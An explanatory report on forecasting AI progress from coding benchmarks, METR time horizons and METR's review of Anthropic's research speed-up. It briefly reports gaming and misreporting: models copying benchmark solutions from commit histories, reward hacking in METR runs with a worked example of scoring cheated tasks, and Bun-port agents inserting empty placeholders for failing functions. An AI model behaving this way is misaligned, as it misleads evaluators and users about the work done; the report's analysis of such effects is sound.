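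The 30% of tasks that are broken don't cap scores at 70%, because some of them have tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers judged this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents put 4.1% in this group. The other broken tasks, which make up 23% to 25% of the benchmark, have hidden requirements or misleading descriptions. An independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* judged a similar share, 15% to 24%, to be unsolvable.

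If all the tasks in that 23% to 25% were impossible, the highest possible score would be 75% to 77%. The best score is higher, so the model must have passed some of them by guessing, remembering or copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test after catching some models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code. Still, most of the rise is probably real. If the best model had passed every faulty task of this kind by a shortcut, it would still have passed about 55% of the benchmark by other means, more than twice the earlier total. The 55% would be too high only if the model had also copied answers to many sound tasks.

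### Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command-line terminal and a goal, and covers more kinds of work than bug fixing. Version 3.0 has 74 tasks in seven domains, and an agent may have to produce a database, a formal proof, a trained neural network or a design for a physical part. The Terminal-Bench team keeps the grading program on a separate system so the agent can't tamper with it. Before accepting a proposed task, the team also runs an agent that tries to cheat on it, to find loopholes.

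The new version is much harder than the last.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

When Terminal-Bench 3.0 was released, the best score on it was 34.4%, by GPT-5.6 Sol. A forecast that AI would reach 80% on Terminal-Bench had therefore already come true for the previous version but was far from true for 3.0.

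In version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, corrected 19 and gave agents a flat eight hours per task. It removed two of the eight because every latest-generation model had solved them in all five attempts. Removing solved tasks lowers a model's score, while longer time limits and corrected tests tend to raise it, so the team reruns the models whenever the first digit of the version number changes. Regular maintenance should prevent faults from accumulating as they did in SWE-bench, but it also interrupts the long series of comparable scores that forecasters need.

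### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

In May 2026, Claude models took 11 days to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) that he wanted Rust because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. Sumner now works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not an independent source. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the result works, having found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun inside the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his own computer.

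Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. He tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file, one Claude agent translated the code, two looked for errors and a fourth made corrections. Up to about 64 agents worked at once. The first full draft didn't compile, and at one point the agents had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix. They then worked through the failures in Bun's test suite until every test passed on six platforms. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

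Sumner made the main engineering decisions. He chose to translate the whole program at once and to keep its design instead of improving it along the way. For most of the 11 days, he watched the agents, read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, for example, agents ran commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work. Later, some put empty placeholders in place of functions that wouldn't compile. Before accepting the new code, he read a lot of it beside the original and checked that the tests were really running.

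The port was vastly larger than any SWE-bench task, but its requirements were clearer and the results were easier to check. The Bun agents had the old program as a full specification of the new one and could run a test suite with more than a million checks as often as needed, while a model working on SWE-bench has an incomplete description and can't see the tests. The port is an extreme example of the verifiable software work that Greenblatt described. Even so, the tests missed 19 known regressions, which are features that worked before a change and fail after it. One feature worked for developers but failed for users because the translated code did necessary work inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds.

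Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, which is about 100 times the labour of one engineer for 11 days. This doesn't show that AI makes engineers 100 times as productive. He says the team would never have done the port by hand, so the agents didn't save a year of planned work. One success also doesn't show how often projects of this size fail.

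### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because each benchmark is useful for only a few years, forecasters also rely on indices that combine many of them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

The index gives each model an ability A, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s. The predicted score is

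score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D))).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases. Taking the logit of both sides gives a simpler form:

logit(score) = s(A − D).

The fitting procedure estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual scores. The formula depends only on differences in ability, so two points on the scale have to be chosen arbitrarily. For example, if Opus 4.8 has an ability of 100 and Fable 5 has 110, their scores in the Terminal-Bench table give version 2.1 a difficulty of 59 and a slope of 0.032, and version 3.0 a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.065. The newer test is harder, and it puts the two models about twice as far apart on the logit scale.

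These values give Sonnet 5 a rating of 93 on both tests. They give Grok 4.5 a rating of 101 on the older test and 97 on the newer one. No single rating reproduces both of Grok's test scores, so a full fit would give it a rating between the two and adjust the other values slightly.

Epoch does this with many more models, and fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 can be compared through the models in between, even if they have no tests in common. The drawback is that each model gets only one ability score, so a model that improves greatly at mathematics but not at all at long coding projects still rises on the index. Todd suspects that mathematics drives much of the ECI at the high end, while Anthropic's version, the AECI, depends more on coding and agent tasks.

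Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a break in the trend in April 2024. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before the break and about 15 points a year after it, in data through December 2025. A later Epoch estimate, which includes models up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. That is close to the earlier estimate of 15, so the ECI gives little sign of a second acceleration by September 2026, though a two-year average could hide a recent one.

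Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives newer models' November scores on Artificial Analysis's combined index, which uses a different scale from the ECI. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, ahead of OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra with 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60. OpenAI's cheaper new model, GPT-6.2 Sol, scored 57, about the same as GPT-6 Astra, but cost $1.01 per task instead of $6.24. The cost of that level of performance had therefore fallen by about five-sixths in under three months. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the FrontierCode 2.0 coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost.

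### From index points to task lengths

An ECI score has no obvious practical meaning, so forecasters often convert it into a time horizon. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives the usual rule of thumb: about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If a model with index score E₀ has a horizon of H₀, a model with score E should have a horizon of

H = H₀ × 2^((E − E₀)/5).

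At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.0 to 4.3 months. The rule comes from models whose horizons METR had measured, so this estimate isn't independent evidence for a doubling time of about four months.

A similar conversion worked fairly well for one model just beyond the earlier data. Before METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview, Todd used Anthropic's index to predict that its 80% horizon would be around 6 hours. METR later measured it at 4 hours, according to Naam. The prediction was too high by about 0.6 doublings, equivalent to three points on the ECI.

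Errors grow quickly as the extrapolation gets longer. Todd later put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, again from Anthropic's index. That is about three doublings above Mythos, or 15 ECI points by the rule of thumb. Starting from 4 hours, 15 points give 32 hours if each doubling takes five points, 54 hours if it takes four, and 23 hours if it takes six. The longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours, so METR can't tell which is right. The relationship between ECI points and hours may also change, for example if models improve faster at mathematics than at long projects.

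Naam argues that the conversion already gives far too high a figure for real work. He calculates that AI models complete 80% of tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. The converted horizons are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how the tasks are timed, since a specialist in the field may be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR times. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, the converted horizons are still three to four times as long. The conversion can therefore be roughly right for METR's tasks and still mislead forecasters about a company's own work.

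### Coding scores and an engineer's job

Low scores on sound benchmarks are useful evidence that AI can't yet replace software engineers. When the best agents failed about two-thirds of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0, a company could not have relied on them to replace engineers who did similar work. High scores are weaker evidence that AI can replace engineers, because somebody has already chosen the problem, described it and written the tests. Engineers spend part of their time on those jobs, and Sumner was still doing some of them during the Bun port.

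Many of the faults in SWE-bench are also normal in software engineering. OpenAI notes that the bug reports and fixes behind the benchmark's tasks often grew out of long discussions between developers. An engineer who doesn't know what to call a function, or which of three bugs to fix, can ask someone, while a model taking the test has to guess, so auditors reasonably count such a task as broken. But if the designers keep only tasks with complete descriptions, a high score doesn't show whether a model would notice missing information and ask the right person for it.

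## How long a task AI can finish: METR's time horizon

In March 2023, the best AI model could finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. Three years later, the best model could do the same for tasks that take at least 16 hours. METR calls this task length the model's time horizon. Because the time horizon has no maximum, forecasters can extend the trend to tasks that take a person a month or a year. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, but argues that forecasters can learn almost nothing from it.

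### Tasks, people and runs

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. METR had noticed that AI agents often have the skill for each step of a job but struggle to string many steps together. METR timed experts on a range of software and reasoning tasks and found that the time they needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

The tasks come from two test collections, RE-Bench and HCAST, and a set of shorter software problems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can grade. Each task also has to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. A typical long task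 is more like debugging a complex system where every fix reveals another bug.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully. For example, if three people finished a task in 2, 3 and 9 hours and a fourth gave up, its length would be the cube root of 2 × 3 × 9, or about 3.8 hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task.

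METR then tests the model, first on a small practice set to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Next, it starts six independent runs on every task in a larger set, with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model got the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, and the reviewers correct those scores. The process takes at least one to two weeks, so new models often have no measured horizon when people are most eager for one.

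A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not the agent. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

### The curve and the 80% horizon

METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% horizon, then

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

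This is the same logistic curve as in the ARC-AGI-2 extrapolation, with task length in place of the date. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is 50%. The slope β is how much the logit of success falls each time task length doubles.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. The logit of 0.8 is ln 4, or 1.386, so the 80% horizon lies 1.386/β doublings below the 50% horizon:

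h₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.386/β).

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first time horizons for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings, so β = 1.386 / 3.42, or about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third.

On the curve, Opus 4.5's chance of success falls very gradually as tasks get longer, from 96% on a one-minute task to 71% on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour task (two working days). The model therefore has no sharp limit at five hours.

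The percentages are also averages over very different tasks. METR found that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again therefore helps on only some of the tasks it fails.

A forecaster's choice of success rate can determine whether a new model looks like progress. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but The Decoder notes that its 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. The two horizons grow at the same rate only if β stays constant, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

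### From four minutes to sixteen hours

METR has revised the set of tasks since 2025, so most models have more than one published value. The table gives 50% horizons, with METR's confidence intervals for the newer set, Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Original tasks (2025) | Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
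| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not measured | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

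Time Horizon 1.1 came out in January 2026 with 228 tasks, up from 170. METR added 73 tasks. It removed 15 and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or the task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Opus 4.5, the upper bound fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

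At the same time, METR switched to different software for running the tests. On the original tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 289 minutes with the old software to 270 with the new, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. On the new tasks, METR tested three models with both, and each model's horizon was almost the same with either. Changes to the tasks and random variation between runs account for most of the differences in the table.

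In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that involved regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. The values in the table down to Opus 4.5 predate the correction. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, which would set the trend back by about a month at the fastest growth rate METR has published.

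### Why the published doubling times differ

People quote doubling times for the same chart that range from three months to seven. They are mostly reading different parts of it.

| Period | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 196 days, with the old values for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| From 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | 89 days (2.9 months) |

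The estimated doubling time depends most on the starting date. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year if it doubles every seven months, the figure METR published in 2025, and about tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months. A four-month doubling time fits the years since 2023 on the newer tasks, though some press accounts attribute it to the original chart.

The change of tasks explains the rest. On Time Horizon 1.1, older models' horizons fell and recent models' rose, so the trend line is steeper. Opus 4.5 was 5.7 doublings above the first GPT-4 on the original tasks and 6.5 doublings above it on the new ones. The two models came out about 32 months apart, so each doubling takes less time on the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two sets measure slightly different trends. It considers the newer set better. But nobody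 chose the tasks by a fixed rule, so a forecaster has no strong reason to treat the 131-day doubling time as right and the 165-day one as wrong.

The right growth rate to project depends on why growth sped up in 2024. One explanation is reinforcement learning, the training by trial and error that produced the reasoning models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable fraction of companies' spending on computing. Companies can multiply it quickly without building new data centres only while it is a small part of that spending.

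The acceleration may also be limited to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. METR's tasks are also easy to check by computer, so a doubling time of three or four months could be right for them but too short for work that is harder to grade.

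METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. METR also sees no sign of the levelling-off that a logistic curve would need. This comparison covered only about a year of the faster growth, so it is weak evidence about whether the doubling time is still shrinking.

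### When a model solves most of the long tasks

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, which looked like a sharp acceleration. However, Opus 4.6 would have been slightly worse than GPT-5.2 at the bottom of the interval and more than three doublings better at the top. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

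An invented example shows where the noise comes from. Suppose a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks, and the set contains nothing longer. The logit falls from 2.20 to 0.85 over three doublings of task length, so β is 0.45, and the curve reaches 50% at about 29 hours. In a set with 31 long tasks, one or two tasks would change the eight-hour pass rate by about five percentage points. The same calculation would give 64 hours if that rate were 75%, and 18 hours if it were 65%.

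Cheating has a similar effect, because reviewers have to decide how to score it. Suppose the model again passes 90% of one-hour tasks. It attempts 20 eight-hour tasks, solves 9 honestly, cheats to pass 4 and fails 7. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 45% and its horizon is 6.7 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 65% and the horizon is 18 hours. Leaving out the four runs gives 56% and about 10 hours. The 6.7-hour horizon is the safest guide to the work a user would get. It may understate what the model could do if it tried the four tasks honestly, but nobody can tell by how much without running them again. When a model cheats often, its horizon is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule.

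METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the expanded set of tasks nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The 80% horizon stays measurable for longer as models improve, because it falls on shorter tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the excitement over Mythos by pointing out that the existing tasks left plenty of room at 80%, and more at 95%. Mythos's 80% horizon of 4 hours is well within the range METR can measure, but it isn't enough to calculate the 50% horizon, which also depends on β. An 80% horizon of 4 hours would correspond to a 50% horizon of about 43 hours if β had stayed at Opus 4.5's 0.41, or 16 hours if it had risen to 0.69.

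### The update of November 2026

METR published its next major revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." The update covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

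Adding longer tasks addresses the shortage described above, but it is much harder to time people on them. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the other 26. Timing three people on each of ten month-long tasks would take two and a half years of paid work, even if nobody failed. So as tasks get longer, time horizons depend more on estimates of how long a person would need. If the estimates for the longest tasks were twice the true times, the strongest models' horizons would look twice as long as they are, an error equal to about three to seven months of progress.

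In METR's judgment tasks, models did work that no program can mark. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are closer to a research leader's work than a programmer's. Designing a good evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring and foreseeing how a result could mislead, while scoring an argument requires judging whether its reasoning is sound or only persuasive.

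METR's employees did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful, according to Newsroom America. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true if the bar marks competent work rather than work that METR would use. That reading is plausible, but Newsroom America doesn't define the bar.

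The result matters more for Superhuman AI Researcher than for Automated Coder. A company could reach Automated Coder with models that lack this kind of judgment, as long as its researchers keep supplying it. Superhuman AI Researcher also requires research taste, so weak evaluation design is direct evidence that models had not reached that milestone in November 2026.

METR's results are poor evidence about when models will do well on hard-to-verify tasks. A move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" has no numerical size, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from it. The results are consistent with judgment improving as fast as coding or lagging behind it for a decade. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist not involved in METR's work, welcomed the more creative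 tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

### Extending the line to a month and a year

A working year is about 2,000 hours, and a twelfth of that is 167 hours. If the horizon doubles every d months, the time needed to grow from a starting length to a target is

d × log₂(target / start).

The table uses two values for the doubling time d. One is 3.6 months, the rate since 2024 on the original tasks, which is also midway between the two recent rates on Time Horizon 1.1. The other is 7 months, METR's long-run figure. There are also two starting points, both for 80% success. The first is Mythos's 4 hours, placed in March 2026. The second is 40 hours in September 2026, which is the top of the range that Todd estimated from Anthropic's capability index, not a METR measurement.

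| Starting point | Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, September 2026 | one month of work | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | one year of work | May 2028 | end of 2029 |
| 4 hours, March 2026 | one month of work | October 2027 | May 2029 |
| 4 hours, March 2026 | one year of work | November 2028 | June 2031 |

For example, 40 hours has to double 2.06 times to reach 167. At 3.6 months each, that takes 7.4 months.

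The two starting points are inconsistent. A horizon of 4 hours in March that doubled every 3.6 months would have reached about 13 hours by September, so the estimate of 40 hours already implies that growth had become much faster or that Mythos's measured value was too low. If growth had become that fast, a doubling time of 3.6 months would be too long for the months that follow; otherwise, the lower two rows are the better guide. A forecaster who starts from 40 hours and then adds further acceleration may be counting the same evidence twice.

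Every forecast date is earlier if AI has to succeed at 50% of tasks instead of 80%. If success rates fall with task length as they do for Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon is 3.4 doublings longer than the 80% horizon, so it reaches a given length about a year earlier at the fast growth rate and two years earlier at the slow one. Forecasts of "month-long tasks" can therefore differ by a year or two just because they use different success rates, even if they agree about the models.

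All these dates assume that growth stays exponential well beyond the task lengths at which METR has timed people. They also assume that a year-long task differs from a day-long one only in length, which is doubtful. Over a year, an engineer learns the code, hears users' complaints and changes the goal. It is hard to turn such a project into a task that a newcomer could do alone from written instructions and a program could grade at the end.

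### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin argues that METR's tasks are so contrived that the trend has no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of his case comes from METR's own list of differences between the tasks and real work. A program scores every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. No task involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

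METR largely agrees about the tasks. Agents did worse on the messier ones in its original study, and METR also found that they did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR also warns that a "two-hour task" would take less than two hours for an experienced employee who knows the project, because the people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new hire.

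METR defends its estimate of how fast time horizons grow, rather than how long they are. In later work it measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for messy work is one-tenth as long but doubles at the same rate, the extrapolation would still work, with a delay of 12 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 23 months if they double every 7.

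The delay stays constant only if messy work improves at the same rate. Naam thinks it doesn't and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' success in October 2026 at 46% on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks and 35% on four-to-eight-hour ones, far below what METR's chart suggests for models of that date. These figures support the view that the gap is large, but one month's data can't show whether it is widening. METR's results in other fields are so far the main evidence that it isn't.

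### Is half the time good enough?

Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low standard, since unreliability is the main weakness of current AI. For software, the objection is weaker when a failed attempt is easy to detect and wastes little time or money, because a company can run the agent again or give the task to a person, but it is much stronger when nobody notices the failure.

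METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human times are hard to pin down. The curve for Opus 4.5, for example, puts its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. Faulty tasks would also ruin the measurement. If 2% of the tasks had graders that rejected correct answers, no model could score 99% without cheating, however short the tasks were.

METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have. The best model's 80% horizon rose about ninefold, from 27 minutes with Opus 4.5 to 4 hours with Mythos, though METR changed the tasks in between. So models are also becoming more reliable on METR's tasks. But going from 80% to 99% is a bigger step on the logit scale than going from 50% to 80%, and a model that always fails even a small share of tasks can't reach 99%.

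### How much depends on the people METR timed

Witkin also says the human comparison rests on an exceedingly small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes them as contractors, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. By either description, they are not typical programmers. On some tasks, only a few of them succeeded.

*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the horizons and carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, whereas METR treats each time as exactly known. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because the people who gave up would probably have taken the longest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

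The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, but the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. The growth rate can therefore be fairly reliable even when the individual horizons are not.

METR believes its task times are probably longer than an experienced employee would need, because the people it hires lack an employee's background. The contractors' failed attempts suggest the times are shorter than the contractors as a group would need. The comparison with employees matters more for forecasting when AI will match a company's own engineers.

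Errors in the recorded times would not cancel out if METR's stronger contractors took on the harder tasks. The times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and recent models would have improved faster than the chart indicates. If each recorded doubling of task length were really 1.1 doublings for a typical contractor, a doubling time of 131 days would become 119. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data and has asked METR for the records that would settle it.

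## Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies have evidence that METR cannot get from its public tests, because they can test models months before release and see how often agents finish the work employees give them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers who had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The same month, OpenAI updated its figures on how well its agents do on real research tasks. Naam uses those figures to argue that AI is far less capable than METR's time horizons suggest.

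### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the evaluation from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in as much time as two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyse data. They saw test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. They also read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees.

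Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive, and it kept some topics out of the interviews.

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR submitted about 100 pages, according to a passage thezvi quotes, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the removed evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on points where METR itself is unsure.

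Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like fast progress. METR had no such stake because it is funded by donations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

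### The measured speed-up

The main measurement that Anthropic allowed METR to publish uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points on the index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR bases its finding of two years' progress in one year on this ratio.

The result depends partly on three models that outsiders can't test. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues on thezvi that the unreleased models also rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump, with the same trend before and after it. The public models alone would leave that possibility open.

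The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. Lorica reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A speed-up is a ratio, so a low starting rate inflates it. To use invented numbers, if Anthropic gained 12 points a year before October 2025 and 23 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If it had really been gaining 16 points a year before, the ratio would be 1.4, with no change in the recent results.

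Anthropic's old rate may have been low. Todd pointed out months before METR's report that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might have caught up. Naam thinks catching up explains much of the acceleration in the public record, and METR lists an unusually slow 2023 to 2025 as one reason its estimate could be too high. A company that is behind can grow quickly for a while by adopting methods others have already proved. But this explanation gets weaker the longer Anthropic keeps up the pace while at the front of the field.

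METR's headline conclusion, that Anthropic is improving its models "around twice" as fast, is its staff's judgment from all the evidence they saw, including the part Anthropic removed, rather than another measurement from the index. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They also limit the claim to well-specified tasks. The AECI measures work that is easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement in other work. METR may also have underestimated the speed-up if AI is taking over more research tasks and accelerating progress further.

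### How much of it is due to AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic today. The 80% is a share of the increase in the rate of progress, not the share of research that AI does. For example, if the rate doubled from 1 to 2 and the causes' effects add up, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. If the effects multiply, AI alone would have raised it to 2^0.8, or about 1.7.

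Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning for the 80%. METR says it is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by scaling its training compute faster than before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Its 80% therefore applies to October 2026, and AI's share over the whole year was probably lower.

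According to Naam's summary of an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and how much came from AI remains an open question. METR's finding about training compute doesn't refute this, because Anthropic also spends money on staff, data and computing power for experiments. The two accounts may overlap. If Anthropic pays for ten times as many AI agents to run experiments, an economist can count the cost as an input while METR counts the benefit as AI's contribution. Forecasters need to separate the effect of spending from that of AI because a company can't keep increasing its spending at an ever faster rate, whereas better models can keep making the agents more useful for the same money.

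METR looked for limits on algorithms, training compute, experiments and data that would hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of serious ones. It isn't confident in that finding because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it got more detailed information.

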